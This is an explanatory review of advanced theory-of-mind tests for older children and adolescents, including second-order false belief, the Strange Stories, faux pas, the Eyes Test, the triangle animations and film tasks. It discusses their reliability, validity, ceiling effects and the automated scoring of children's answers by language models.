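# Advanced theory of mind tests for children and adolescents, and the validity of measuring mindreading in people and AI

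## Theory of mind after age five and what makes a test valid

Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to oneself and others, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. For example, an onlooker is mindreading when she sees a man patting his pockets at a locked door and concludes that he wants to get in and thinks he has his keys on him. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978. Early research dealt mostly with preschool children and with autism. Psychologists have since become interested in older children, adolescents and adults, who find the preschool tests too easy.

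### The false-belief task

The standard test for young children measures whether they understand that someone can hold a mistaken belief about the world, which is called a first-order false belief. A doll named Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child the belief question, which is where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's real location and ignored what Sally thinks.

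The experimenter also asks where the marble is now and where Sally put it at the start. These control questions check memory or comprehension without requiring mindreading. A child who gets them wrong has not followed the story, so a wrong answer about Sally is hard to interpret. If a child answers both correctly but still says Sally will look in the box, the child has failed only to work out where Sally thinks the marble is.

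Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, tested the hypothesis that autistic children cannot attribute beliefs to others, using a puppet play of this kind devised by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. For comparison, they also tested typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome, which helps to separate trouble with beliefs from general learning difficulty. In 2001, Wellman, Cross and Watson pooled 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. In the early studies, older preschoolers passed consistently and younger children erred systematically. Later researchers found conditions under which some three-year-olds do better.

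### Where the preschool scale runs out

Understanding false beliefs is one of several insights children develop about other minds. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu arranged five tasks from easiest to hardest. The tasks require a child to understand that two people can want different things, that they can believe different things about the same situation, that someone who has not looked inside a container does not know what is in it, that someone can be wrong about what a misleading container holds, and that a person can feel one emotion and show another.

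Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, in *The Mind Behind the Message* (2012), gave these tasks to 184 Australian children, 68 of them typically developing, and added a sixth. In the added task, a boy promises a sunny day for a picnic, it pours, and a girl says that it's a lovely day for a picnic. The child has to explain why she said that. For 59 of the 68 typically developing children, the answers fitted a perfect Guttman scale, in which anyone who passes a task also passes every easier one. The typically developing children's pass rates by age were as follows.

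| Task | 3–5 years (23 children) | 6–7.5 years (16) | 7.5–11.5 years (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| Diverse beliefs | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| Knowledge access | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| False belief | 43% | 69% | 100% |
| Hidden emotion | 22% | 50% | 79% |
| Sarcasm (the added task) | 4% | 50% | 41% |

Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, draw attention to the hidden-emotion results. Half of six- and seven-year-olds and 79% of the oldest group passed this task, the hardest of the original five, which leaves little room for adults to differ. Everyone in the oldest group passed the other four tasks, so 23 children scored five out of five, six scored four, and only the hidden-emotion task distinguished between them.

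The groups are small, so the finer differences in the table deserve little weight. Eight passes out of 16 are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%, and the apparent drop in performance on sarcasm between the two older groups is probably noise. The ceiling on the first four tasks is much less likely to be due to chance. *Measuring Theory of Mind* (2024), which presents a new tablet-based test for children, similarly concludes that this scale does not suit typically developing children much older than seven or eight, and notes that it has only one item for each ability.

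Advanced theory of mind means the mindreading skills that develop after about age five. Understanding sarcasm is one example. Another is understanding that someone can be wrong about what another person believes, which children usually manage at around seven or eight.

### New concepts, or better use of old ones

Psychologists disagree about what these later skills consist of. Some think children keep acquiring new concepts of mind, much as they earlier acquired the concept of a false belief. Peterson and colleagues, for example, treat understanding sarcasm as a further step in this sequence. Others think a typical six-year-old already has the main concepts and gets better at using them flexibly and accurately.

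Hughes and Devine, in *Individual Differences in Theory of Mind from Preschool to Adolescence*, take the second view of middle childhood. They argue that the tasks on which schoolchildren improve require no insight beyond an understanding of desires and beliefs, so the improvement must have another source. They propose social experience, language and executive function, which includes the ability to resist impulses and shift attention. Their argument depends heavily on how one counts concepts. To understand the picnic remark, a child has to picture a speaker who believes one thing, says the opposite and does not mean to deceive. This could be a new concept or a combination of old ones, and we cannot tell which description is right from pass rates alone.

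How to build a test depends on what develops after age five. If children acquire new concepts, a test should consist of pass-or-fail tasks in a fixed order, with enough items per concept to rule out luck. A group in which everyone passes every task has finished that part of development. If children instead get better at using concepts they already have, the same result is a defect in the test, because people should still differ. The tester then needs items that get harder without requiring a new concept, and perhaps partial credit, time limits, or situations in which nobody prompts the child to think about minds.

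Yeung and colleagues argue that once people have all the concepts a task requires, the concept view can explain the remaining differences in their scores only as measurement error, which should not predict anything of interest. Yet they cite studies in which children keep roughly the same rank order over time, and in which scores correlate with social competence. A defender of the concept view can reply that older children still differ in which of the later concepts they have acquired. That reply works for a nine-year-old's understanding of sarcasm but is less convincing for adults.

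Hughes and Devine draw a related contrast between two accounts of why some children are slow to pass false-belief tasks. On the "developmental lag" account, these children are like late walkers and will catch up. On the "genuine variation" account, the early difference is a sign of a more lasting one. Scores are moderately stable in the preschool years and in middle childhood, which favours genuine variation, but they add that only about 1% of theory-of-mind studies follow children over time, and most of those cover short intervals in early childhood. Stable scores could also reflect language ability, since a child with a good vocabulary at six will probably have a good one at ten. If the tests depend heavily on language, children could keep the same rank order even if they hardly differed in mindreading.

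### Reliability, guessing and ceilings

A test score reflects luck, mood and the quirks of particular items as well as the ability being measured. Reliability is the consistency of scores across items, occasions or raters. If a test has internal consistency, children who do well on one false-belief story tend to do well on another. If it has test-retest reliability, a child who ranks high in March should still rank high in April. When children answer in their own words, the test also needs inter-rater reliability, which means that different people score the same answers similarly. Peterson and colleagues had a second person, who did not know the children's ages or diagnoses, score 90 answers to the sarcasm question, and the two scorers agreed on 97% of them.

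Guessing is one source of inconsistency. A child who guesses between two places passes one item half the time and three in a row one time in eight. Guessing can also greatly inflate a group's pass rate. If six children in ten pass a single two-choice item, and everyone who lacks the concept guesses, then only two in ten have the concept, because half of the other eight pass by luck. Young children often do not guess, however. If they consistently choose the real location, they score zero, and the pass rate needs no correction.

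Stricter scoring can fail children who understand false belief. One who slips on one item in ten will get three out of three only 73% of the time. Control questions are of limited help against guessing, because a child who has followed the story can still guess about Sally. Asking children to explain their answers helps more. In the original hidden-emotion task, a child who had correctly said that the boy felt sad could pass by pointing to either of the other two faces on a card of three. A random point would therefore succeed two times in three, so Peterson and colleagues also required children to explain why the boy tried to look that way.

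A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when most test-takers score at or near the maximum. The oldest group in the table shows what it does to reliability. Researchers usually report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. When children who pass one item tend to pass the others, the variance of the total score exceeds the sum of the item variances, and alpha rises towards 1. In the oldest group, scores varied only on the hidden-emotion task, so for the original five tasks these two quantities are equal and alpha is zero. The same tasks can rank a mixed group of preschoolers well. Reliability is therefore a property of scores in a particular group, and a figure from four-year-olds is weak evidence of how reliable ten-year-olds' scores are.

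Unreliable scores also weaken every correlation that involves them. The correlation we can expect between scores on two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If two tests measure exactly the same ability and each has a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A weak correlation between two mindreading tests may therefore mean that they measure different things, or only that their scores are unreliable.

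### What a score can support

A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call the unobserved ability that a test is meant to measure a construct, which here is mindreading. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct. A test can fall short by covering too little of the construct, as when a test of false belief alone is used to measure all of theory of mind. It can also fall short when scores depend on auxiliary demands, which are anything a task requires besides the ability in question, such as remembering a long story or putting an explanation into words.

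Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same construct. For example, a child who does well on mindreading stories should also do well on mindreading films. Factor analysis uses the correlations between scores to infer how many underlying dimensions they share. Hughes and Devine describe a study of ten-year-olds in which three advanced tests, one using stories, one animations and one silent film clips, all reflected a single factor. This result would be expected if all three tests measure mindreading, but also if they all favor children who express themselves well.

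For that reason researchers look for discriminant validity, evidence that a test is not mainly measuring something else, such as vocabulary. Peterson and colleagues found that typically developing children's language scores correlated at 0.65 with the number of mindreading tasks they passed. With language held constant, age still correlated with mindreading at 0.37, and the researchers concluded that the scale captures progress beyond language. But the oldest children averaged 21.85 out of 22 on the language test, so controlling for their scores could not remove any differences in language that the test was too easy to detect.

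Criterion validity is how closely test scores relate to an outcome that the tested ability should affect. In one study that Hughes and Devine cite, theory-of-mind scores at age six predicted teachers' ratings of social competence at age ten. Some papers, including *Measuring Theory of Mind*, use the term for agreement with an established test of the same ability, which is closer to convergent validity.

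Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same construct in the same way in each group. Results on the hidden-emotion task give reason to doubt this. In the Australian study, nine of the 44 autistic children passed that task while failing false belief, the reverse of the usual order. Only one of the 68 typically developing children did so, and none of the 31 deaf children. Two children with the same total score can therefore have passed different tasks, depending partly on diagnosis. This is a reason not to compare totals alone, although it is not a formal test of invariance, which would check whether each item relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups.

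*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), attaches validity to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so the phrase "a valid test" is misleading. For example, there is good support for taking a four-year-old's success on the Sally story, with control questions and enough items, as a sign that the child understands false belief, but almost none for using the same story to find the better mindreaders in a class of ten-year-olds, since nearly all of them will pass.

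A test's validity depends as much on the population tested as on the test's purpose. Only 52% of the deaf children in the Australian study passed the false-belief task, against 100% of hearing children of about the same age. These deaf children had hearing parents and had learned to sign late. Earlier work by Peterson, Wellman and Liu found that deaf children who grew up with signing parents moved through the scale as fast as hearing children, so the low pass rate does not show that deafness itself prevents mindreading. Evidence from preschoolers also does not establish what a correct answer from a language model means. A language model is a program that produces text after training on a vast amount of human writing, which may include the story of Sally many times.

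## Tests that use stories: second-order belief, Strange Stories and faux pas

Children find a story much harder when one character is wrong about what another character believes than when a character is wrong about an object, as Sally is about her marble. Psychologists call a mistaken belief about someone else's belief a second-order false belief. In 1985, Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer introduced a test of whether children understand such beliefs, using a story about two children and an ice-cream van.

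### Second-order false belief

*Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes a version about a brother and sister, Murat and Ayla. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer, gives none to Ayla and leaves to help their mother. Ayla is upset and moves the chocolate to a toy box. Murat sees her do it through a window, but she doesn't notice him. Later, while both children are out, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The experimenter asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look for it.

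| What happens | Where the chocolate is | Where Murat thinks it is | Where Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat puts it away and leaves | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Ayla moves it, and Murat sees her | Toy box | Toy box | Drawer |
| Their mother moves it while both are out | TV stand | Toy box | Drawer |

The right answer is the drawer, because Ayla doesn't know that Murat saw her. A child who says "TV stand" is giving the chocolate's real location. A child who says "toy box" has worked out what Murat believes, which takes first-order reasoning, but has not considered what Ayla knows about him. In the standard version the mother never moves the chocolate, so "toy box" is both the real location and the place where Murat will look, and the experimenter cannot tell which of the two a child had in mind.

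Arslan and colleagues gave the longer version to 72 five- and six-year-olds, and 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's belief and 29% matched the real location. Earlier results are mixed. In a study of 35 American children with an average age of nearly seven, 58% of answers were correct and none matched the real location. In preliminary results from another group of five- and six-year-olds, 60% of answers did. Arslan and colleagues think five-year-olds can already reason about beliefs about beliefs and mainly lack practice with questions that require it. Their data fit that view, but a child who lacked the concept might also answer with Murat's belief.

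Experimenters usually ask several questions before the test question. *The social dimension of mindreading* uses an adapted version of the Birthday Puppy story, in which a mother plans to surprise her son Peter with a puppy but tells him he is getting a basketball. Peter finds the puppy in the basement without her knowing. His grandmother then asks the mother whether Peter knows what he is getting, and what he thinks it is. The child being tested has to say how the mother would answer. The researchers excluded children who failed either of two control questions, one about the true situation and one about who did not know it.

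Scoring rules differ. In *Desires and beliefs*, children earned one point per story for a correct second-order answer and another for a correct justification, so the maximum score across the two stories was four. The second-order answer counted only if the child also got the first-order question and at least two control questions right.

Children usually start to pass second-order belief tests between the ages of five and eight, depending on the story, and the tests soon become too easy. White, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting the Strange Stories*, gave the ice-cream story and the puppy story to 41 typically developing children aged seven to eleven. 90% passed the ice-cream story and 97% passed the puppy story.

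Some of the difficulty has little to do with understanding minds. The child must remember who saw what and in which order, and the question "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look?" has one clause inside another. Using fewer words does not always make a task easier. *Children's Pronoun Interpretation Problems Are Related to Theory of Mind and Inhibition* used a verbal task instead of its low-verbal counterpart because the low-verbal one had proved much harder for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

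### Right answers from first-order reasoning

Suppose a test writer shortens the chocolate story. Both children see the chocolate go into the drawer, Ayla leaves, and Murat moves it to the toy box. The experimenter asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The right answer is again the drawer, but the child being tested only has to realise that Ayla still thinks the chocolate is there. A child with only first-order reasoning can therefore always answer correctly, even though the question refers to a belief about a belief.

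The full story has a weaker form of the same problem. A child who forgets that Murat was at the window will assume he still thinks the chocolate is in the drawer, and will give the right answer for the wrong reason. Asking whether Murat knows where the chocolate went reveals this mistake.

*Measuring Theory of Mind* reports such a flaw in a test toolkit that Marinis and colleagues released in 2023. The film clips and answer choices together let children get second-order items right by first-order reasoning, so a high score on those items is poor evidence that a child understands beliefs about beliefs.

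The researchers wrote new items for their own tablet test. In one, a clown watches an acrobat try three trampolines, only one of which works. The clown then swaps the good trampoline with a faulty one, not knowing that the acrobat sees the swap. The child picks which of three clips shows what the clown expects the acrobat to do. In the correct clip, the acrobat heads for the faulty trampoline that the clown swapped in. In the other two, the acrobat goes either to the good trampoline, as the acrobat really will, or to the faulty one that nobody moved.

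A child who misses that the acrobat was watching would still choose the correct clip. The control items are designed to detect this. In these items, the clown knows that the acrobat saw the swap, so the right choice is the good trampoline, and a child who ignores what the acrobat saw gets it wrong. Children who fail both control items score zero on all four test items in the block. However, a child who picks clips at random has a five in nine chance of getting at least one control right. The app also skips the second-order block for children who score below two out of four on first-order items.

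Forty adults took the finished test and, as the researchers had expected, performed at ceiling on every item. Improving the items therefore does not make second-order belief a useful measure for older people.

### Strange Stories

Francesca Happé published the Strange Stories in 1994 for older and more able autistic people. *What Do You Have in Mind?* describes the original set, which has 24 stories about pretence, sarcasm, persuasion, double bluff, misunderstanding and the like, plus six control stories. After each story, the experimenter asks whether what the character said was true, and then why the character said it. The first question checks comprehension, while the second calls for mindreading and the child answers it in their own words.

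*A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* reproduces the double bluff story, in which an army has captured an enemy soldier and wants to know where his side's tanks are. His captors know that the tanks are either by the sea or in the mountains, and they are sure he will lie. When they ask him, he truthfully says that the tanks are in the mountains. To explain his answer, a child has to see that the soldier expects his captors to disbelieve him and search by the sea.

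*Theory-of-mind in individuals with Alström syndrome is related to executive functions*, a study of people with a rare genetic disorder, describes a typical scoring rule. An answer earns two points for the exact mental state, one for a correct mental state in general terms or a correct physical consequence, and none if it is unrelated. Under this rule, "He knows they'll think he's lying, so they'll go to the sea" earns two points. "To save his tanks" earns one because it is true but leaves out what the soldier expects his captors to think. "He was scared and told them" should earn none, even though it mentions a feeling, because it doesn't explain the trick.

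Other researchers score answers differently. In *Theory of Mind Development in School-Aged Left-Behind Children in Rural China*, an answer had to refer to the mental state explicitly to earn two points, and could earn one by implying it. *What Do You Have in Mind?* mentions studies that gave one point per correct story, and a graded scheme that reserves two points for answers covering both thoughts and feelings. Taken literally, the graded scheme would give the best answer about the tanks only one point, because that answer doesn't mention a feeling. Researchers also use different numbers of stories, often five or eight. Averages from different studies are therefore hard to compare meaningfully unless the studies used the same stories and the same scoring rule.

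The original control stories, which concerned physical events, were so easy that everyone in Happé's study scored at ceiling on them. An autistic child who did badly only on the mental stories might therefore have had trouble with any story that required inference. Later researchers wrote eight harder control stories for a brain-imaging study of adults, along with passages of unconnected sentences that tested memory. When White and colleagues gave these to children, the physical stories were harder than the mental ones, partly because they required knowledge of the world that many children lacked. White and colleagues then rewrote the physical stories to match the mental ones in difficulty and added stories about animals and natural events. With matched controls, a gap on the mental stories alone is much better evidence of a problem with mindreading.

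Children improve on the Strange Stories over a long period. O’Hare, Bremner and colleagues (2009), in *A Clinical Assessment Tool for Advanced Theory of Mind Performance*, tested 140 typically developing children aged five to twelve to give clinicians norms for comparison. Scores differed between age groups, and the youngest children scored lowest but still reached about a third of the maximum. Some ideas, such as persuasion, were too hard for them. Boys and girls did not differ significantly, but a sample of this size could easily miss a small difference. The sample also averages fewer than 18 children for each year of age, so the norms for any single year are approximate. O’Hare, Bremner and Nash (2010) published an erratum correcting the story labels in one table.

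Children can still improve on the Strange Stories at ages when second-order stories are nearly useless as a test. Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement*, gave five of the Strange Stories to about a thousand English children aged eight to thirteen, who averaged 5.65 points out of ten. But the Strange Stories also demand more language skill. A child must follow the story, find the reason and put it into words, so a child who understands a bluff but says only "to trick them" may lose a point.

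### Faux pas

Someone commits a faux pas when he upsets or embarrasses another person by accident, because of something he doesn't know or has forgotten. *Recognition of Faux Pas by Normally Developing Children* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and Stone, 1999) introduced a test of whether children notice a faux pas. The materials, the *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues, 1999), consist of ten faux pas stories and ten control stories, which the experimenter mixes at random.

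In one story, Kim helps her mother bake an apple pie for her uncle's visit and tells him she made it just for him. He says that it looks lovely and that he loves pies, except for apple. The experimenter then asks four questions:

1. Did anyone say something they should not have said?
2. What was it?
3. What kind of pie had Kim made?
4. Did Uncle Tom know that it was an apple pie?

If the child answers no to the first question, the experimenter skips the second. The pie question tests comprehension, and the last question tests whether the child understands that the uncle spoke out of ignorance and meant no harm.

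Noticing the blunder is different from understanding its cause. A child may know that it is rude to criticise food someone has made for you, and so pick out the remark, but believe that the uncle was being nasty. Another child may realise that he didn't know about the apples but see nothing wrong with what he said. The test is also easier than it first appears, because the experimenter supplies the explanation and the child only has to say yes or no. The correct answer to this last question is "no" in all ten faux pas stories, so a child who always says "no" answers it correctly every time. None of the questions is about how Kim felt.

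A child gets one point for a faux pas story only if all the answers are right. A low total can therefore come from missing the blunder, forgetting the story or misjudging what the speaker knew, so the instructions recommend also looking at the comprehension and belief questions separately. They also mention giving one point per correct answer, and include the advice: "Basically, use common sense." A child who gets three of the four questions right in all ten stories would score 30 out of 40 with one point per answer, but zero out of ten with one point per story.

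Each control story resembles a faux pas story but has no blunder. In one, Kate gives her neighbour a fruit pie, and he says he especially loves fruit pies. A child who finds fault with every remark will do badly on these stories. The right answer to some of their belief questions is "yes", which helps to catch children who say "no" out of habit. However, one question mistakenly swaps the giver and the receiver. Simon buys Robert a toy car, but the experimenter is supposed to ask whether Simon knew that Robert had given it to him. A child who has listened carefully has no good answer, and a scorer who follows the all-or-nothing rule may take away the point.

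Typically developing children get better at the faux pas test between about seven and eleven. Part of that improvement could come from learning manners. A child must know what customers and staff do in a restaurant to see why a man should not ask another customer to mop up his coffee. Several stories also assume a British school, with dinner ladies and games of rounders, so a child from elsewhere may have more to work out.

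### Scoring answers in children's own words

Most answers to faux pas questions are short enough to check against a key. Scoring the Strange Stories depends more on judgement, which takes time and can differ between scorers. Devine and colleagues argue that open questions are still worth using because a list of possible answers can prompt a child to think about minds. They cite research in which multiple-choice versions were easier and less closely related to social outcomes.

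In the Alström study, two scorers agreed on 92% of the answers. Such percentages can flatter, because some agreement happens by chance. If two people each gave full marks to a random nine answers in ten and no marks to the rest, they would agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha, a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

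This measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level. Devine and colleagues trained two research assistants, whose agreement on the individual Strange Stories ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. These values are high, but they come from a trial set of 30 children's answers. Afterwards, only one assistant scored each answer, with weekly meetings to settle hard cases.

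The same team tested whether a computer could replace human scorers. They trained three programs on human-scored answers to five Strange Stories and six questions about silent film clips, given by 1,135 children aged seven to thirteen. They then compared each program's scores with those of human scorers on answers from 1,020 other children.

| Program | How it works | Mean alpha across the 11 questions | Lowest and highest |
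|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Uses counts of words, letter sequences and parts of speech | 0.57 | 0.48–0.69 |
| BiLSTM | Neural network that takes word order into account, trained only on the children's answers | 0.73 | 0.65–0.82 |
| DistilBERT | Neural network trained first on a large amount of general text, then on the children's answers | 0.86 | 0.80–0.93 |

DistilBERT agreed with human scorers almost as closely as trained people agreed with each other. The comparison was fairly demanding because the new children came from a different part of England than the earlier group, typed their answers instead of writing them by hand, and wrote nearly 50% more. The researchers found measurement invariance between human and DistilBERT scores, meaning that a child of a given ability was equally likely to get 0, 1 or 2 points from either. Both sets of scores were also about equally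 related to teachers' ratings of social competence.

These results show that the program closely reproduces the human scorers' judgments. If the scorers undervalue clumsy but insightful answers, the program probably will too. The invariance test compared scoring methods, not groups of children, so it doesn't show whether both the scorers and the program are harsher on some children, such as those who speak another language at home. Because the program is a neural network, its scores also don't reveal which features of an answer earned the points. Devine and colleagues trained it only on English answers from British children.

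Scorers, human or automatic, might reward children for writing a lot or for using words like "think" and "want". When the researchers accounted for length in the human scores, the questions still measured something in common. They also counted how often children mentioned any mental state, appropriate or not. On average, children did so in about four of the five Strange Stories but earned only 57% of the points, so mentioning a mental state was not enough for full marks.

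*Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading* extends this work by testing large language models as scorers of answers from people aged 13 to 30. The benchmark was again the scores given by trained human coders, so if a model correctly credited a good answer that the coders had missed, its score would count as an error.

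## Tests that use faces, animations, films and live tasks

In a story test, a child hears or reads most of what she needs to know, whereas in everyday life she has to notice a frown or a hesitation herself, usually while something else is going on. Psychologists have therefore built tests from photographs, animations, films and live instructions. These tests don't require the child to follow a long story, but most still depend on language in some way.

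### The Eyes Test

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, participants see photographs of the area around people's eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the first version, for adults, in 1997. It had 25 photographs, each with a pair of opposite words such as "concerned" and "unconcerned". Participants could get about half right by guessing, and a typical score could be close to the maximum.

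Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) made the test harder in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version*. It now has 36 photographs with four words each, and the wrong words are closer in tone to the right one. For example, one photograph originally came with "serious" and "playful", but now comes with "serious", "ashamed", "alarmed" and "bewildered". They also removed basic emotions such as happiness and fear, and items that people could solve just by checking where the eyes were pointing. Participants can look up any word in a glossary.

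Nobody can check what the people in the photographs were thinking, so the researchers set the right answers by consensus. They proposed a target word and three alternatives for each photograph and showed them to eight judges. If fewer than five judges chose the target, or more than two chose the same alternative, the researchers changed the words and tried again with new judges. They then gave 40 photographs to 225 adults and kept an item only if at least half chose the target and no more than a quarter chose any one alternative. Four items failed, including one on which 32% of the adults chose the target and 40% chose one of the alternatives.

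This method works if most people read faces correctly. It can't identify someone who reads faces better than most people, because her answers count as wrong whenever they differ from the majority's. On the most contested item kept in the test, only 52% of the adults chose the target, so nearly half of their answers counted as wrong.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only part of mindreading. A participant has to recognise that a woman looks worried, but not work out what she is worried about. The Sally story instead tests whether the participant can work out exactly what Sally believes. Psychologists dispute whether choosing a word for a pair of eyes requires any reasoning about mental states.

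*Studies of Theory of Mind* adapted the test for children by using simpler words. One photograph comes with "surprised", "joking", "sure about something" and "happy", and the right answer is "sure about something". This time the choices of 19 children aged ten to twelve determined the answer key. The study kept an item if more than half of these children chose the target and no more than a third chose any one alternative, which left 28 of the original 36 photographs. On three of these, the target got ten of the 19 votes, the minimum needed. On another, seven children chose the same alternative, which is more than the rule allowed.

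The same 19 children were also the oldest comparison group. They averaged about 21 out of 28, against 18 for eight- to ten-year-olds and 13 for six- to eight-year-olds. These gaps probably exaggerate development somewhat, because the researchers had already dropped the photographs on which the oldest children disagreed with the answer key.

Guessing is a bigger problem for the youngest group. A child who guesses on every item gets seven right on average. Baron-Cohen and colleagues count nine or more as better than chance, but a guesser scores that high about one time in four. A threshold of 12 is safer, because a guesser reaches it only about 3% of the time. The youngest group's average is just above 12, so the test is a poor way to rank children of this age.

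The main skill the test requires besides mindreading is vocabulary. The Transmitter's *New tests extend prospects for 'reading the mind in the eyes'* explains that an autistic child with a low score may be unable to recognise the emotion or merely unable to name it. The researchers included a control task in which children judge from the same photographs whether each person is male or female. A child who does well on it was evidently looking at the eyes, but may still have trouble with the harder words in the main test, because the control task uses only "male" and "female". Time limits may also affect scores. TEDS, a British study of twins, gave 12-year-olds one minute for each item in the children's version.

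### The Frith-Happé triangles

The Frith-Happé animations contain no faces or speech. A big red triangle and a small blue one move around a screen for 34 to 45 seconds, and the participant has to make sense of the movement. There are 12 clips of three types:

- **Random:** The triangles drift about without interacting.
- **Goal-directed:** One triangle responds to what the other does. *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients*, a study that used the clips with pain patients, lists fighting, following, chasing and dancing.
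- **Mental:** One triangle tries to influence what the other thinks or feels, by coaxing, mocking, surprising or seducing it.

The first two types are controls. Someone who sees scheming in every clip will do well on the mental clips but badly on the random ones.

In the original procedure, participants describe each clip in their own words, and scorers rate each description for intentionality and appropriateness. Intentionality scores run from 0 for mere movement to 5 for an attempt to affect another's mind. "They just move around" scores 0, which is the right level for a random clip, while "The big triangle tries to persuade the small triangle" scores 5. Appropriateness scores run from 0 to 3, depending on how well the description fits the plot.

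Scoring descriptions takes time, so in 2011 Sarah White and colleagues devised a multiple-choice version. Participants say which of the three types each clip belongs to, for a score out of 12. After each mental clip, they also choose from five feelings for each triangle, for a score out of eight. They don't have to put an explanation into words, but here too the listed options can prompt them to think about minds. Livingston, Shah and colleagues later put the test online for adults, in *Further developing the Frith–Happé animations*.

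*A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* (Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in 1,546 Danish 16-year-olds. Each adolescent described a clip and then categorised it. To compare the answers, the researchers divided the intentionality scores into three levels to match the three types of clip. The ranges below cover the four clips of each type.

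| Type of clip | Chose the right type | Described it at the matching level | Both methods gave the same result | Cronbach's alpha: choices / intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85–98% | 78–97% | 83–96% | 0.32 / 0.52 |
| Goal-directed | 32–89% | 87–97% | 39–88% | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| Mental | 73–97% | 33–60% | 35–61% | 0.36 / 0.51 |

The methods disagreed most on the mental clips, which matter most for measuring mindreading. On one of these, 97% of the adolescents chose the right type but only 33% gave a description that reached the top level. Some may have recognised a mental interaction only because it was among the options. Others may have understood the clip but described only the action, because the tester asked them to say what happens. On one goal-directed clip, by contrast, 87% gave a description at the goal-directed level, but two thirds categorised the clip as mental. Andersen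 and colleagues suspect that the clip itself looks like more than a physical interaction.

The number of mental clips that an adolescent categorised correctly correlated at only 0.20 with the intentionality score for the same clips, partly because both measures had low reliability. With alphas of 0.36 and 0.51, even two measures of the same ability would be expected to correlate at only about 0.43. The alphas are low partly because most adolescents did so well, with an average of 3.6 out of four on categorising the mental clips. Agreement between scorers on the descriptions ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, so scorer disagreement was not the main problem.

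The test also did little to distinguish the 54 adolescents with an autism diagnosis from the others. They categorised the mental clips equally well, and their descriptions of those clips were not significantly worse. They chose fewer correct feelings (an average of 4.6 out of eight, against 5.3), and the only other significant differences were on random and goal-directed clips. White and colleagues, by contrast, had found large differences between 16 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults. Autistic adolescents who agree to a long examination probably have milder difficulties than most, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Even so, the Danish results are a good reason not to use either method to look for small differences among ordinary adolescents.

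### Films

Films can show people's faces and gestures within a recognisable situation and plot. *Silent Films and Strange Stories* introduced the Silent Film task as a film counterpart to the Strange Stories. Devine and Hughes gave both tests to 230 children aged eight to thirteen. In the Silent Film task, children watch clips from *Safety Last!*, a 1923 Harold Lloyd comedy. After each clip, they explain in their own words why a character acted as he did, and each answer earns up to two points.

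In one scene of the film, two men who are behind with the rent hide inside their hanging overcoats when the landlady comes. To explain the scene fully, a child has to say that the men want her to think the room is empty. "They can't pay" gives their motive but not the belief they are trying to create. The child has no dialogue to follow, but has to notice the relevant details while the film is running and then put the explanation into words. The film therefore helps a child who struggles with long stories to understand the situation, but does little to help one who struggles to write. Results from the two tests suggest a common factor, and in *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood* 460 children took both tests twice, a month apart.

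ToMotion is a newer film test for adolescents, which Smit, Knoors and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Theory of Mind in Adolescents With Language and Communication Problems*, based on the Strange Stories. Its 12 clips show everyday scenes, for instance in a school canteen or by the lockers, and deal with white lies, irony, double bluff and similar topics. One version is in spoken Dutch with short, simple lines, and the other is in Dutch sign language. After each clip the tester asks three questions:

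1. What did you just see happen?
2. Why did the last speaker say that?
3. What would you do if you were the other person?

Each answer earns up to two points, so the maximum is six per clip and 72 in total. The first question shows whether the adolescent notices the relevant details without prompting. However, a third of the points are for describing what happened, which doesn't always require explaining anyone's thoughts. The last question also measures more than understanding. An adolescent who thinks people should be honest may give a tactless reply even when she recognizes that a friend is telling a white lie.

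The researchers tested 61 adolescents: 34 typically developing, 13 with developmental language disorder, and 14 who were deaf or hard of hearing. The groups' average scores, adjusted for age, were 52, 49 and 42 points. Scores well below 72 suggest that the test is not too easy to show differences among typically developing adolescents. Participants did better on the first question than on the other two, as the researchers had predicted, but the third was not harder than the second.

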